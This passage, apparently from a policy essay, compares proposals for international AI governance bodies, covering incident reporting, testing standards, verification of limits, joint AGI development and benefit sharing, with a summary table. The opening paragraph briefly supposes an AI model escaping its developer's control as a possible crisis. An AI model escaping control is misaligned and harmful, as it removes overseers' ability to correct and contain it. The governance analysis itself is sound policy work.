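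Another drawback of waiting for a crisis is that different crises would favour different bodies. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals, governments might concentrate on security and access, and an alliance could act without China. If a model escaped its developer's control, a common limit would seem more urgent, and leaving China out would be harder to defend. Governments should therefore have more than one draft ready.

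### Which design suits which task?

The proposals agree more about individual tasks than about the body as a whole. For instance, hardly anyone wants to limit incident reporting to a few allies or to rely on informal promises for a ban on superintelligence.

The proposals disagree more about who should set testing standards. Some would leave this to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), while Trager and colleagues would create a new international organisation. Kristina Fort, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that the safety institutes could write standards faster because of their expertise, although other countries might see them as less legitimate. The institutes could also draft standards and pass them to ISO, which would combine speed with broader approval.

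The proposals disagree most about joint development. Forethought wants allies to build AGI together so that they have enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. Scher and colleagues would allow a globally monitored project only after several years of demonstrated success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). A government cannot adopt both plans at once, because one would fund much larger training runs and the other would forbid them.

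| Task | Form that proposals favour | Breadth that proposals favour | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Informal agreement, backed by national laws | Broad | Whether reporting is useful in itself or mainly a step towards a treaty |
| Setting testing standards | Network of institutes or a standards body, possibly with a treaty later | Narrow at first, but with China if the tests are to trigger a pause | Whether institutes, ISO or a new organisation should write the standards |
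| Verifying limits | Treaty | United States and China first, then every state with relevant chips or laboratories | Where to set the limit, who inspects, and whether China must be a founder |
| Developing AI jointly | Treaty with shares and weighted votes | Nine allies, with later members buying in | Whether anyone should build such systems yet |
| Distributing benefits | Part of a wider treaty, or a separate body open to all | Broad | Whether to reward only members or also outsiders that cooperate |
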